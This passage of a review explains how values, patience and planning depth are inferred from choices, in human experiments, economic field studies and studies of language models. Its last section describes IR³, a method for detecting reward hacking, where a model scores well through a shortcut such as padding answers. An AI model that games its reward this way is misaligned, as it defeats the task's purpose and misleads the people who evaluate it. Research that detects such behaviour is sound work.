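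Active choice is more complicated with people than with simulated agents because the test can change the attitude it is meant to measure. Chen and colleagues assume that a driver's envelope stays fixed, but acknowledge that people adjust their view of a risk as they experience it. If the observer makes the leading car brake more often to learn about the driver's caution, the driver may come to expect more braking and change their attitude to the risk.

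### Predicting habits without inferring values

People's actions can be predicted without inferring what they value, so successful prediction is weaker evidence for an inferred value than it would otherwise be. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) predicts people's actions with short computer programs that need not contain a reward function. Its method, ROTE, uses a language model to write many Python programs that could have produced the observed behaviour. It then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to programs that fit the behaviour better, allowing for occasional deviations, and combines their predictions of the next action.

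Ten people moved around a grid containing walls and coloured blocks, following their own interpretation of ten scripts, such as patrolling clockwise. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of a recording and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted the recorded people's behaviour about as accurately as these observers did, and more accurately than both a system that first infers goals and beliefs and a neural network trained to copy behaviour.

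ROTE did best on repetitive patterns, such as moving up where possible and otherwise down. Human observers were much better than ROTE at predicting patrols and tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The experiment somewhat favoured programs, because the recorded people were following scripts. But much everyday behaviour, such as walking home the same way, is habitual too. Jha and colleagues say that their work concerns only predicting actions.

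Kim and colleagues' study of state-dependent foresight used data from 52 people playing a road-crossing game and 47 playing a highway-overtaking game. In this study too, plain imitation with no reward function predicted behaviour more accurately than their method, by about 4 percentage points in the road-crossing game and 8 in the highway game. The inferred reward did differ from the behaviour. It was higher for stepping forward than for waiting in all ten combinations of road position and traffic that they examined, although people more often waited in six of them. A reward for getting across, combined with planning around cars, would produce that pattern, but so might other combinations of reward and planning.

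### Measuring how far ahead people look

Choices can reveal more about planning if the experimenter sets the reward. In *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, Sass, Gönner and colleagues (2025) had 57 younger and 50 older adults steer a spaceship between planets that added or removed fuel points. Each round allowed three moves. A player could move to the next planet, which always succeeded, or jump to a distant one, which succeeded 90% of the time in some rounds and 50% in others.

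People tended to plan fewer than the three available steps ahead, and older adults planned fewer than younger ones. In the model that best fitted their choices, people also ignored the less likely landing places and planned as if each jump would reach its target, but valued the jump less because it was uncertain. This saves effort by cutting a full plan from 64 branches to 8. In simulations, this planning shortcut lost no points when jumps were 90% reliable, and reduced performance to 89% of the optimum when they were 50% reliable.

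This suggests another explanation of the choice at the fork. Someone who leaves the 10% branch out of their plan takes the shortcut however much they dread the illness. They needn't be impatient or enjoy risk, and they might state the odds correctly if asked. In the spaceship game, though, people risked only points by ignoring an outcome, so they may pay more attention to an unlikely illness.

Sass and colleagues set the discount rate to 1 because they couldn't estimate it and planning depth together. A player who cares less about later fuel and one who doesn't look that far ahead make similar choices, so a short inferred depth could partly reflect impatience. *Forward Planning in a Population‐Based Alcohol Use Disorder Sample* (2025) uses a similar model to infer planning depth from the first choice in each round, in a group for whom it is very important to distinguish not looking ahead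 from caring less about the future.

Planning depth also depends on the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), people collected gems in puzzles that required planning between one and eight steps ahead. At each level of difficulty, a model that planned exactly as far ahead as the puzzle required best explained most of their initial choices. So if someone plans only two steps ahead on an easy task, an observer shouldn't conclude that they can't foresee an illness ten steps away.

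Kim and colleagues tested whether inferred foresight reflects stable traits, but the evidence is weak. In the road-crossing task, people whose foresight varied more between situations reported less anxiety (a correlation of −0.30), but this was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for game scores. On the highway, people who reported more impulsive behaviour increased their foresight more when a car was ahead (a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment). However, training the model several times on the same highway data gave quite different values for this change in foresight.

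Randomness affects how carefully people choose as well as how they plan. In *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 100 people each. Participants chose a path down a branching tree of treasure chests labelled with points. Depending on the experiment, a label might be meaningless, a chest's value might change before the participant reached it, or the game might reverse a choice between left and right. As any of these became more likely, people spent less time on their first choice.

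The models that best fitted participants' choices looked a limited number of steps ahead and treated the environment as deterministic. In these models, greater randomness in the environment lowered β, the reliability parameter. Lei and colleagues interpret this as a sensible way to save effort, since comparing options carefully helps less when the outcome depends more on luck.

A β that changes between environments can mislead an observer who compares choice frequencies across them. The earlier calculation with four forks recovered γ = 0.8 and h = 60 by assuming the same β at each one. If β is actually half as large in setting D, where the chance of illness is 40%, the same calculation gives γ ≈ 0.83 and h ≈ 48. The observer would then mistake some of the agent's carelessness for patience and a milder dislike of illness. To avoid this, the observer could first measure β in each setting with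 choices whose rewards they already know.

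## Field data on real choices

An experimenter can set a player's rewards by paying for points. Economists who study how people buy food, protect their health or travel can't set the rewards, so they have to make assumptions instead. They infer what people value using dynamic discrete choice models, and the discount factor is one of the things they most often have to assume.

Rawat and Rust explain that economists infer preferences mainly to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars very heavily for a long time, with almost no variation in the tax, so copying past behaviour couldn't predict what people would do under a different one. Gillingham and colleagues used choices made under the high tax to infer what Danes want from their cars, then simulated other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could leave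 most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

### What the economists' model assumes

Economists attribute the apparent randomness in people's choices to influences that the observer can't see. The standard model assumes that these influences follow a bell-like curve called the extreme value distribution. This assumption leads to the Boltzmann formula, which economists call the logit model.

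The standard model also assumes the private influences are independent from one period to the next. A walker's bad knee violates this assumption because it makes every long detour unpleasant. An economist who doesn't know about the knee sees someone who keeps taking the short way despite the risk, and may attribute this to impatience.

Even with these assumptions, the model has far more unknowns than the choices can determine. In a problem with ten states and two actions, the person's policy consists of ten independent numbers, but Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns across the discount factor, the rewards and the person's beliefs about what follows each action. Economists usually deal with this by assuming that people's beliefs match the true odds, that the discount factor is known, and that one action in each state has a known reward. Rawat and Rust warn that if the last assumption is wrong,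 the model can fit every observed choice and still wrongly predict how people would respond to a new policy.

Occasionally the reward is known. Anderson and colleagues studied professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win the game. They could therefore use the direction of each serve to learn about what the server believed would work. In most real choices, neither the beliefs nor the rewards are so obvious.

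### Why patience has to come from somewhere else

Suppose someone decides today whether to buy a ticket for an outdoor swimming pool tomorrow. The model ends after tomorrow. A ticket holder can swim or stay at home, and staying at home is worth zero.

If the forecast is sunny, 61% of people buy a ticket, and 95% of ticket holders go swimming. Under the logit model, the value of holding a ticket tomorrow is minus the logarithm of the probability of staying at home, which is −ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0. Today's choice then satisfies

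log-odds of buying = d × 3.0 − c,

where d is the weight on tomorrow and c is the displeasure of paying today. The log-odds are 0.45. If d is 1, c must be about 2.55, and if d is 0.5, c must be about 1.05. Patient people who hate paying and impatient people who hardly mind it buy equally often.

This holds for any number of periods. Rust proved a version of it in 1994, as did Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov extend it to people with present bias in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They use O'Donoghue and Rabin's two parameters, δ for ordinary discounting and β for the extra factor on everything after the present. Once the utility of one option is fixed at zero, exactly one set of utilities reproduces all the choices for any β and δ the economist assumes.

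The proof works backwards from the last period, where there is no future and the choices give the utilities directly. One period earlier, the economist uses those utilities and the assumed β and δ to calculate what the future is worth, then attributes whatever part of the choice the future doesn't explain to present utility. The economist repeats this step back to the first period. Present utility always absorbs the error from a wrong discount factor, so the error never leads to a contradiction.

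### Changing the future and nothing else

An exclusion restriction is the assumption that something observable affects the future but not the present reward. It stops the present utility from absorbing the error. In the pool example, the observable can be the weather forecast, if paying for a ticket is equally unpleasant whatever the forecast.

Suppose that when the forecast is rain, only 20% of people buy a ticket, and half of the ticket holders swim. The inference then takes three steps:

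1. Tomorrow's choices show what a ticket is worth then: 3.0 in the sun and −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.7 in the rain. The difference is 2.3.
2. Today's log-odds of buying are 0.45 when the forecast is sunny and −1.39 when it is rain, a difference of about 1.84.
3. The displeasure of paying is the same in both cases, so it cancels. The weight on tomorrow is 1.84 / 2.3 = 0.8.

Changing the odds and delays at the four forks served the same purpose, because it altered what came after the first step but not the step itself.

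The answer depends on the restriction being true. If a sunny forecast also puts people in a good mood, which makes buying a ticket 0.5 units more pleasant, the true weight on tomorrow is only about 0.58. The answer also depends on how much people trust the forecast. People who give tomorrow full weight but think each forecast has a 10% chance of being wrong would buy tickets at the same rates as people who trust the forecast fully and give tomorrow a weight of 0.8. An economist who assumes everyone trusts the forecast would mistake their doubt for impatience.

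Several restrictions can expose some of these errors. A third forecast would give two equations for one weight, and if no weight satisfied both, something in the model would have to be wrong. Abbring and Daljord point out in *Identifying the discount factor* (2020) that without any exclusion restriction, no data on choices and states could contradict the model. They find that with one such restriction, the data generally narrow the discount factor to a finite set, which may contain more than one value.

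### Separating present bias from steady impatience

In the pool example, the weight on tomorrow is β × δ. A weight of 0.8 could mean strong present bias with no other discounting (β = 0.8, δ = 1) or steady impatience with no present bias (β = 1, δ = 0.8). These two cases look the same over two periods but can in principle be distinguished with a third, because the weight on the day after tomorrow is 0.8 in the first case and 0.64 in the second.

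Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov study sophisticated agents, who take their future temptations into account when they choose. With two exclusion restrictions, the data give two polynomial equations in β and δ. These equations usually have a finite number of solutions, and if they have none, the model is wrong.

In practice the two parameters are hard to separate. In the three-period version, β and δ appear in the equations almost entirely as a product, and they enter differently in only one term. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov simulated 100 data sets of a million people each, with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, and estimated both parameters from each set. The estimates were spread along the curve where β × δ = 0.4, so only the product was fairly precise. Fitting a model without present bias to such data gave a discount factor of 0.40.

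The product βδ may be enough to predict tomorrow's purchases, but judging welfare on the long-run view requires knowing β and δ separately, because that view treats β as an error and δ as a preference. On that view, someone with β = 0.4 and δ = 1 needs help to act on their own wishes, while someone with β = 1 and δ = 0.4 doesn't, even though the product is 0.4 in both cases.

The difficulty comes partly from the method. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov contrast it with an example from the economist Richard Thaler, in which people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. That reversal is direct evidence of present bias, and it appears when the immediate reward varies. An exclusion restriction holds the immediate reward fixed, so the evidence must come indirectly, from how people prepare for their own later reversals. Even Thaler's example requires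 an assumption about utility, since someone who is unusually hungry today would make the same choices.

### Margarine and other groceries

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov applied the method to American households' purchases of margarine. Each household could buy one of four brands or a different kind of spread. The state consisted of the four prices and the brand of margarine the household had last bought, since people often stick to a brand.

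The exclusion restriction is that brand B's price doesn't affect how rewarding it is to eat brand A, as long as A's price and the brand the household last bought are the same. But B's price today helps predict its price in later weeks, and buying A now makes the household more likely to stick with A, so a household that looks ahead should consider both. The comparison is useful only if the household wasn't already loyal to A, because otherwise buying A wouldn't change its future loyalty. Sorting prices into 30 bands gave 120 states and 3,400 usable pairs.

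An earlier analysis of the same data, by Daljord, Dubé and Kong, assumed exponential discounting and found a discount factor of 0.41 per week. At that rate, a benefit four weeks away counts for less than 3% of its value. Shoppers probably give little thought to future margarine prices, since it is hard to believe that the same households discount their rent or their health this steeply. If so, 0.41 reflects how much they plan for a cheap purchase and is weak evidence about their patience.

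The estimates that allow for present bias are not public. Daljord died in June 2020, and his co-authors removed them from the version they released in 2025 because they could no longer access the data and nobody had cleared the results for publication. The paper does report that β was hard to separate from δ in the margarine data, as it was in the simulation.

### Mammograms and a disputed proof

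Preventive health care is closer to the choice between a risky shortcut and a safer option, since it has an immediate downside and reduces a risk later. In *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Fang and Wang studied women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram. Their model allows for partial naivety, meaning that a woman may foresee only some of her future present bias. They found evidence of both present bias and naivety, which would help explain why so many women don't have mammograms.

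We can interpret the estimates as facts about the women only if we know that no other values would fit the data equally well. Fang and Wang offered a proof that, with enough exclusion restrictions, almost all data sets generated by the model determine its parameters. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on “Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting”*, showed that the proof does not establish this.

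The proof relies on having more equations than unknowns. For almost any list of numbers that could serve as data, such a system has no solution. Fang and Wang reasoned that since the model generated the data, at least one solution must exist, and concluded that it must be the only one. But data that the model can generate are among the rare exceptions, and the theorem they used does not establish how many solutions exist in those cases.

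Abbring and Daljord give an example of a model in which three observed numbers all equal a₁ + a₂, so there are three equations and two unknowns. Nearly all triples of numbers contradict this model because they aren't equal. When the three numbers are equal, we can learn only the sum, not a₁ or a₂ separately. Similarly, the data could identify only the product of present bias and ordinary discounting, not each factor.

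The estimates could still be right even though the proof is faulty. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov think their own results support a later study of welfare benefits by Chan, which built on Fang and Wang's idea. They also think Fang and Wang's model may be identified. But until someone shows that it is, the mammography data are compatible with present bias and naivety without clearly requiring either.

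### Bed nets and reported beliefs

Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2025), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, dealt with the problem of beliefs by asking people what they believed. They studied households in rural Odisha, India, where malaria is common and the households could buy insecticide-treated bed nets on credit. The households expected malaria to be very costly and believed strongly that the nets prevent it, yet nearly half bought none.

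This is the same puzzle as the risky shortcut, and the survey rules out one simple explanation. The reported beliefs also serve as the exclusion restriction. A household's beliefs about what will happen later should affect its purchase only through the value it places on future outcomes, so how strongly it responds to those beliefs shows how much weight it gives to the future. Survey questions about choices between earlier and later rewards give imperfect signals of whether a household is consistent, naive or sophisticated.

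| type of household | approximate share | estimated β |
|---|---|---|
| consistent | one third | 1 (by definition) |
| naive | one half | 0.06 |
| sophisticated | one sixth | 0.16 |

The consistent households had a discount factor close to one. The estimates for the others imply very strong present bias, with a naive household giving a future loss of 100 the weight of an immediate loss of 6 (β = 0.06). Mahajan and colleagues calculate that, because present bias reduced investment in nets, the median household had extra malaria costs of about four times the price of a net, before discounting. A naive household would give that future loss the weight of only about a quarter of the net's price today, so it can dread malaria and trust the net but still not buy one.

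An observer who assumed that all these households were patient would have concluded that half of them hardly minded malaria. Allowing for present bias avoids that conclusion, but a β as low as 0.06 deserves some suspicion, because it depends on people acting on the beliefs they report. If households exaggerated every difference in risk tenfold when interviewed, their purchases would respond only a tenth as strongly to the reported differences. A household with no present bias would then appear to have β = 0.1. Random errors in the answers would also weaken the measured link between beliefs and purchases, making people look more present-biased than they are.

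The estimates for naive households need more assumptions than those for the other types. In the general version of the model, the data determine the preferences of consistent and sophisticated households exactly but only put bounds on the discounting of naive ones. Mahajan and colleagues also found that the types differ in their tastes as well as their discounting, and that ignoring this makes present bias look even stronger.

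The study also shows that buying a commitment device, which is commonly used to identify sophisticated people, doesn't prove that the buyer foresees temptation. The nets need regular re-treatment with insecticide, which is easy to put off. Households could buy a net alone and pay for re-treatment later, or choose a contract that included two re-treatments from the start. Naive households chose the contract more often than sophisticated ones, even though it should appeal to people who know that they will procrastinate. One possible reason is that someone who fully expects to re-treat the net sees no harm in paying for it in advance.

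### Four ways to reach an airport

Sierra Leone's international airport lies across an estuary from the capital, Freetown. There is no bridge, and the drive around takes more than six hours on bad roads. Travellers therefore have to choose among crossings that differ in speed and safety, much like the agent at the fork. *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life* (León and Miguel, 2016) uses these choices to estimate how much travellers would pay for safety.

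| crossing | fare | time | deaths per 100,000 passenger-trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| water taxi | $40 | 45 minutes | 2.55 |
| hovercraft | $35 to $60 | 40 minutes | 3.88 |
| ferry | $2, or $5 for the VIP section | 70 minutes, plus 30 by bus | 4.43 |
| helicopter | the highest of the four | 12 minutes | 18.41 |

León and Miguel interviewed 561 travellers in 2012 about that day's crossing and up to four earlier ones, which gave them data on 1,793 trips. The hovercraft and helicopter ran only in some years, so many people had chosen from different options at different times. Travellers took the ferry on 57% of trips, the water taxi on 25%, the hovercraft on 16% and the helicopter on 2%.

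The quantity they estimated is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people trade money for a lower risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $10 to reduce their risk by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death, and the VSL is $1 million. It plays the role of h at the fork, measured in dollars. In León and Miguel's model, the value of a crossing is

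(1 − risk of death) × VSL − fare − hourly wage × hours,

plus private influences that the researchers can't see.

For someone whose time is worth $30 an hour, the water taxi costs $38 more than the ferry but saves 55 minutes, worth $27.50, so its net extra cost is $10.50. It also reduces the risk of death by 1.88 in 100,000. The model therefore implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) above about $560,000 if this person takes the water taxi, and below that if they take the ferry. For someone whose time is worth $10 an hour, the dividing line is about $1.5 million. Above roughly $41 an hour, the water taxi is both safer and cheaper once time is counted, so no positive VSL can explain taking the ferry.

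From all the trips together, León and Miguel estimated an average VSL of $577,000 for African travellers and $924,000 for the rest, who mostly came from rich countries. These estimates control for people's ratings of each crossing's comfort, noise, crowding, location and clientele. Without those ratings, the estimates were $295,000 and $1,011,000. Including them nearly doubled the figure for Africans because a dislike of noise or crowds was no longer counted as an attitude to the risk of death. The intervals around all these estimates are wide.

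Lower earnings and more fatalistic attitudes accounted for about a third of the remaining difference between the groups. How long people expected to live had no clear effect. The African travellers were also far from typical. On average they earned about $30 an hour, after adjusting for local prices, and more than three quarters had a university degree.

### What if the travellers were wrong about the risks?

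The model assumes that travellers know the accident record, but they knew only part of it. Although 63% correctly ranked the helicopter as the most dangerous crossing, 60% thought the ferry was the safest, and only 7% correctly chose the water taxi.

People's stated reasons suggest that these errors affected their choices. Safety was a reason for 84% of those who took the ferry and 80% of those who took the hovercraft, but only 43% of those who took the water taxi, the safest of the three. In 2012 the hovercraft fare dropped to $40, the same as the water taxi's. Someone who then chose the hovercraft over the water taxi to save five minutes, with time worth $30 an hour, would appear to have a VSL below $190,000. If they chose it because they thought it was safer, their choice doesn't show that their VSL is that low.

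If everyone misjudged the differences in risk by the same factor, the error would be fairly easy to correct. Choices depend on the VSL multiplied by the perceived difference in risk, so if people thought the differences were half as large as they are, the true VSL would be twice the estimate. Errors about which crossing is safer are worse. If travellers wrongly believe the ferry is safer, those who value their lives more are more likely to choose it, and an observer who uses the accident record will infer that they have a lower VSL.

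León and Miguel checked whether the results differed for people who were likely to be better informed. Sierra Leoneans, who would have followed the accidents in the local news, had a similar VSL to other Africans. Excluding people's first trips, or trips in the months around an accident, hardly changed the estimate. These checks count against the idea that uninformed newcomers explain the result. They can't rule out a mistake that locals and regular travellers share, and the belief held by 60% of the sample may well be such a mistake.

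The travellers may not have been so wrong, though. The water taxi's low risk estimate rests on a single recorded accident since the service began in December 2008. A second, equally deadly accident would have doubled its rate to 5.1 per 100,000, above the ferry's. With so few accidents, a traveller could reasonably have believed the ferry was safer, and an observer who treats the recorded rates as the true odds may misjudge that traveller's choice.

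### What if they were impatient?

Impatience works differently here than at the fork, where the illness came ten steps later and discounting made it seem small. A crash happens during the crossing, but most of the resulting loss lies in the future.

The African travellers expected to live about 43 more years on average. If a VSL of $577,000 is the discounted value of those years, each year is worth about $13,500 with no discounting, $33,000 at a discount rate of 5% a year, and $115,000 at 20%. The same willingness to pay for safety could therefore come from patient people who value each year modestly or from very impatient people who value each year highly. The travellers' choices of crossing can't distinguish these explanations, because every option puts the same future at stake.

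A traveller may also be in a hurry, and the effect on the estimate depends on which crossings they are comparing. Suppose someone earns $10 an hour but, with a plane to catch, would pay $40 to save an hour. If they take the water taxi instead of the ferry, a model that values their time at $10 an hour attributes the choice to safety and infers a VSL above $1.5 million. At $40 an hour, the choice implies only a VSL above about $71,000. Haste has the opposite effect when the choice is between the water taxi and the helicopter. The helicopter saves 33 minutes but adds a risk of death of nearly 16 in 100,000, which someone with a VSL of $924,000 would pay about $147 to avoid. Even ignoring the higher fare, they would take the helicopter only if they valued their time at more than $266 an hour. If the model assumes a lower value, it underestimates their VSL.

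These uncertainties matter because governments use such figures to decide what to build. León and Miguel apply their estimate to a proposed airport that travellers could reach by road. They calculate that it would prevent about 9.5 deaths a year, a benefit of $5.5 million at the African VSL. If travellers had underestimated the differences in risk by half, the benefit by their own values would be $11 million, and a government that used the lower figure would undervalue the airport because of their mistake.

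### Route choice at the scale of Google Maps

In the Google Maps study, Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Rawat and Rust know of no larger application of IRL, and they report that using this reward to recommend routes improved route quality by 16% to 24% worldwide.

That is a large practical gain, and it shows that the method can handle a road network far too large for the older economic techniques, which have to solve for the value of every state. Route choice also suits the usual assumptions. People repeat the same kinds of trips, most of the consequences arrive within the hour, and a wrong discount rate does little harm over so short a time.

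The 360 million parameters may not represent what travellers value. There are more than three parameters for every trip, and many different rewards would recommend the same routes. A road can have a high reward because drivers like it, know it, or have never tried the alternative. The reason hardly matters for recommending routes on the same roads, but it would matter to a city deciding whether to build a new road or pay to make an old one safer.

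The fitted reward is most likely to be misleading about safety. Traffic and hills are obvious to anyone who drives the route, but a driver can use a dangerous junction for years without an accident and never learn how dangerous it is. If many drivers do so, the fitted reward will put too little weight on safety, and the app will send more people through the junction. Those recommendations would still score well on any measure that rewards agreement with the routes drivers choose.

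## Language models as the observed agents

Researchers can give a language model the same choice a hundred times, each time with no memory of the others, or restart it halfway through a task with one line of the record changed. They can observe a traveller to Freetown's airport make one crossing on one day, but they can't have her choose again with the same memories and a different accident record. They can also instruct a model to hold particular priorities, which gives them something to check an inference against.

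However, it's less clear what they are measuring. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) cites earlier work in which models' choices changed with the order of the options, how the models were questioned and how the task was presented. If a model takes the shortcut under one description of the fork and the detour under another, there may be no single h to infer.

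### Fitting values and planning errors together

Abels and colleagues infer a model's values and its planning errors from the same choices. Their Preference-Behavior Model (PBM) scores an outcome by

U = [m((1 − s)X + sY) − q|X − Y| + eE] / 10,

where X is the model's own earnings, Y is its partner's and E is an environmental outcome. The weight on money is m, and s is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's earnings. A positive q is a dislike of inequality and a negative q is a taste for it, while e is the weight on the environment. The sizes of m, q and e must add up to 1, because otherwise one could double all three, halve the reliability parameter β, and predict exactly the same choices.

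Five more parameters describe how these values lead to actions. A discount factor δ reduces the weight of later rounds, and ω is the probability that the model plans only one step ahead on a given choice. The precision β plays its usual role in the Boltzmann rule. A repetition bias b makes the previous action more or less likely, and a lapse rate ε allows for choices made at random. With 11 possible actions, the probability of an action is

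(1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × its probability under full planning + ω × its probability under one-step planning] + ε/11.

The choices came from three games with a scripted partner. Each game lasted one to five rounds, and both players received 10 tokens per round. In the public goods game, a contribution lowers the giver's payoff and raises the partner's. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of what they kept if their combined contribution is too small. In the common-pool game, both draw on a shared stock that collapses if they take too much. The instructions included the partner's rule, so the model didn't have to guess what the partner would do.

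Abels and colleagues ran three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, under 24 persona profiles. Of these, 23 had target weights and described a set of priorities in words, such as caring only about the environment, or equally about one's own money and other people's. The remaining profile had no priorities. For each game, model and profile, the researchers used 500 scenarios and repeated 100 of them ten times. They also gave the models 15 questionnaires of one-off choices, such as how to divide money with a stranger. Ten were established tests, and the researchers designed the other five.

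The inferred weights followed the instructed ones closely overall. The correlation was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 for the questionnaires. The averages show where the agreement was weaker:

| instructed weight | inferred from games | inferred from questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| inequality, −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| inequality, −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
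| inequality, +1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| partner's share, 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| partner's share, 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| money, 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| money, 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| money, 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

The method easily distinguishes selfish profiles from generous ones, but in the games it hardly distinguishes a weight of one third on money from a weight of one half. Results also varied between games. For models instructed to care only about the environment, the inferred environmental weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game.

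The cause of that 0.42 is unclear. The models may not have followed the instruction there, the game may not have separated the weights well, or the PBM may describe the models' choices badly. A test on simulated players with known weights and planning errors would have helped identify the cause, but Abels and colleagues report none. Instructed weights are a weaker standard because nobody knows whether the models act on them.

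The PBM did predict choices in scenarios that the researchers had held back from the fit. On all six measures of prediction in all three games, it did significantly better than a version that fixed the values at the instructed weights and fitted only the five behavioural parameters. Fitting the values while assuming nearly perfect planning also gave worse predictions. Fitting the values and modelling imperfect planning therefore both improve prediction, but as in the fork example, good predictions don't guarantee that the inferred values are right.

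A PBM fitted in one game also predicted choices in the others. In most of the 18 combinations of model, source game and target game, Abels and colleagues found that the transferred PBM matched the model's action more often than a perfect planner that followed the instructed weights. The exceptions were Qwen in the common-pool game and Muse when the fit moved from the common-pool game to the public goods game, where the PBM did modestly worse. PBMs fitted in the collective-risk game best predicted choices in the other two. But these tests carried over the behavioural parameters along with the values, so they don't show that the values alone would transfer.

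The models' questionnaire answers were poor predictors of how they played the games. Without any persona, all three models answered as if their partner's money mattered about as much as their own, but in the games they gave it almost no weight. In every game, they earned more for themselves than the questionnaires predicted.

### Short planning or selfish values

Suppose a model plays two rounds of the public goods game with a partner who copies the model's previous contribution. Each token contributed returns 0.6 to the giver and gives 0.8 to the other player. If the model contributes a token in the first round, it loses 0.4 immediately but gains 0.8 in the second round, because the partner contributes an extra token.

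A purely selfish player contributes in the first round if its δ is above 0.5. A player that looks only one step ahead contributes if it gives the partner more than a third of the weight it places on money. An observer who sees only the first round can't tell a selfish player with foresight from a generous one without it.

The observer can tell the two players apart in the second round because, with no future to plan for, the selfish player keeps its tokens and the generous one contributes. Once the observer knows how much a player cares about its partner, it can use other first-round choices to infer how far ahead the player plans. Varying the length of the game and the partner's rule works like the economists' exclusion restrictions, because it changes the future consequences of a choice but not its immediate payoffs.

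Abels and colleagues used the same reasoning when they compared models' questionnaire answers with their choices in games. They looked only at final rounds, where a short planning horizon can't explain a difference between the two because there are no later rounds to plan for. The models still favoured themselves more than their answers had suggested.

As Abels and colleagues say, fitting values and errors jointly doesn't establish a unique split between them. Their priors give more weight to long planning and few errors, so if the data in the two-round example were ambiguous, the fit would favour the selfish player with foresight. The PBM can also account only for the types of error it includes. A model that miscalculated its partner's return would do so in the final round too, and the PBM could attribute the mistake to selfishness. A misleading phrase in the instructions could have the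 same effect. Each game had only one description and each persona only one wording, so nobody knows how much the estimates depend on the phrasing.

### How errors can look like preferences

Language models make some errors that the PBM has no parameter for. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied one of them by giving three sizes of Gemma 2 a set of buttons with unknown average payouts and 50 presses. A good player tries the buttons before settling on one, but the models settled too early. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried four on average and the two larger ones tried 6.5. They then mostly pressed the best button they had found, which Schmied and colleagues call greediness.

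An observer could easily mistake this for impatience. Suppose one button always pays 0.5, and an untried button is equally likely to be one that always pays 0 or one that always pays 0.8. Trying it loses 0.1 on average now, but gives a 50% chance of finding a button that pays 0.3 more on every later press. With many presses left, it is worth trying for any γ above about 0.4. If the player doesn't try it, an observer who assumes that the player understands the value of exploring would conclude that γ is below about 0.4. But the player might be perfectly patient and never have considered what it could learn.

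The smallest model also tended to repeat actions in its history. Schmied and colleagues showed the models histories in which one button appeared repeatedly. With many repetitions, the smallest model chose that button up to 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, while the largest chose it only 14% of the time. The PBM's repetition parameter could account for some of this effect, but a method without one would infer that the smallest model preferred the button.

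The models didn't always make the right choice, even when they had identified it. Their written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but 64% of the actions that followed correct reasoning were greedy. Further training by reinforcement learning made the models explore more and narrowed the gap between reasoning and action. Gemma 2 is an old and fairly small family of models, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

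A single choice may not show whether a model is too greedy or too random. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) describes tests that gave models a record of earlier button presses and asked for the next one. The scores depended heavily on how the researchers had produced the records, so it was hard to tell from individual choices which error a model was making. In longer runs, however, the models behaved quite differently from the standard methods used for comparison.

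Irrelevant objects can also look like goals. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B walk through a grid to a goal square. In some grids it needed a key to open a door. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasteful moves were towards the key. An IRL method would assign the key some value, but the model may only have associated keys with progress, which is their role in most games that have them. The model also made more mistakes in larger and more crowded grids, and an observer could misread those mistakes as a sign that it cared less about the goal.

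Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate such errors by estimating the same model's beliefs and values independently. They trained classifiers to read its position, and whether it had the key, from its internal activity. They then used IRL to infer how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap is

expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken,

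where both averages use the decoded beliefs. An action that makes sense given those beliefs and values has a gap of zero.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. In the decisions where every classifier identified the state correctly, the averages were 0.514 and 0.288. The model's poor choices therefore don't seem to come from confusion about its position.

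The gap is only as reliable as the inferred values, though, and these predicted only 29% of new actions before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. If the inferred values are wrong, a sensible action can look inconsistent. The clearest evidence comes from three cases that don't depend on those values, in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. IRL could explain this only as random error or a preference for standing still. However, Okcu and colleagues asked for these reports separately, so the model may not have used that information when it chose its action.

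They also tracked when each choice formed by interrupting the reasoning and forcing an answer. The preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text also stated a clear choice, the preference nearly always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens. Some of the written reasoning may therefore defend a choice the model has already made, which is a problem for an observer who treats it as a record of the model's beliefs.

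### Comparing a model before and after training

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use IRL more narrowly, to detect reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring well by a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose, such as padding an answer because longer answers score higher. They study models trained on a reward that imitates human ratings and try to infer what that training taught the models to pursue.

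Their method compares the trained model with the version that existed before this training. For each prompt, it takes one response from the trained model and four from the earlier one, then trains a separate network to score the trained model's response highest. In theory, the resulting reward is

R = log(probability after training / probability before training) + a constant for each prompt.

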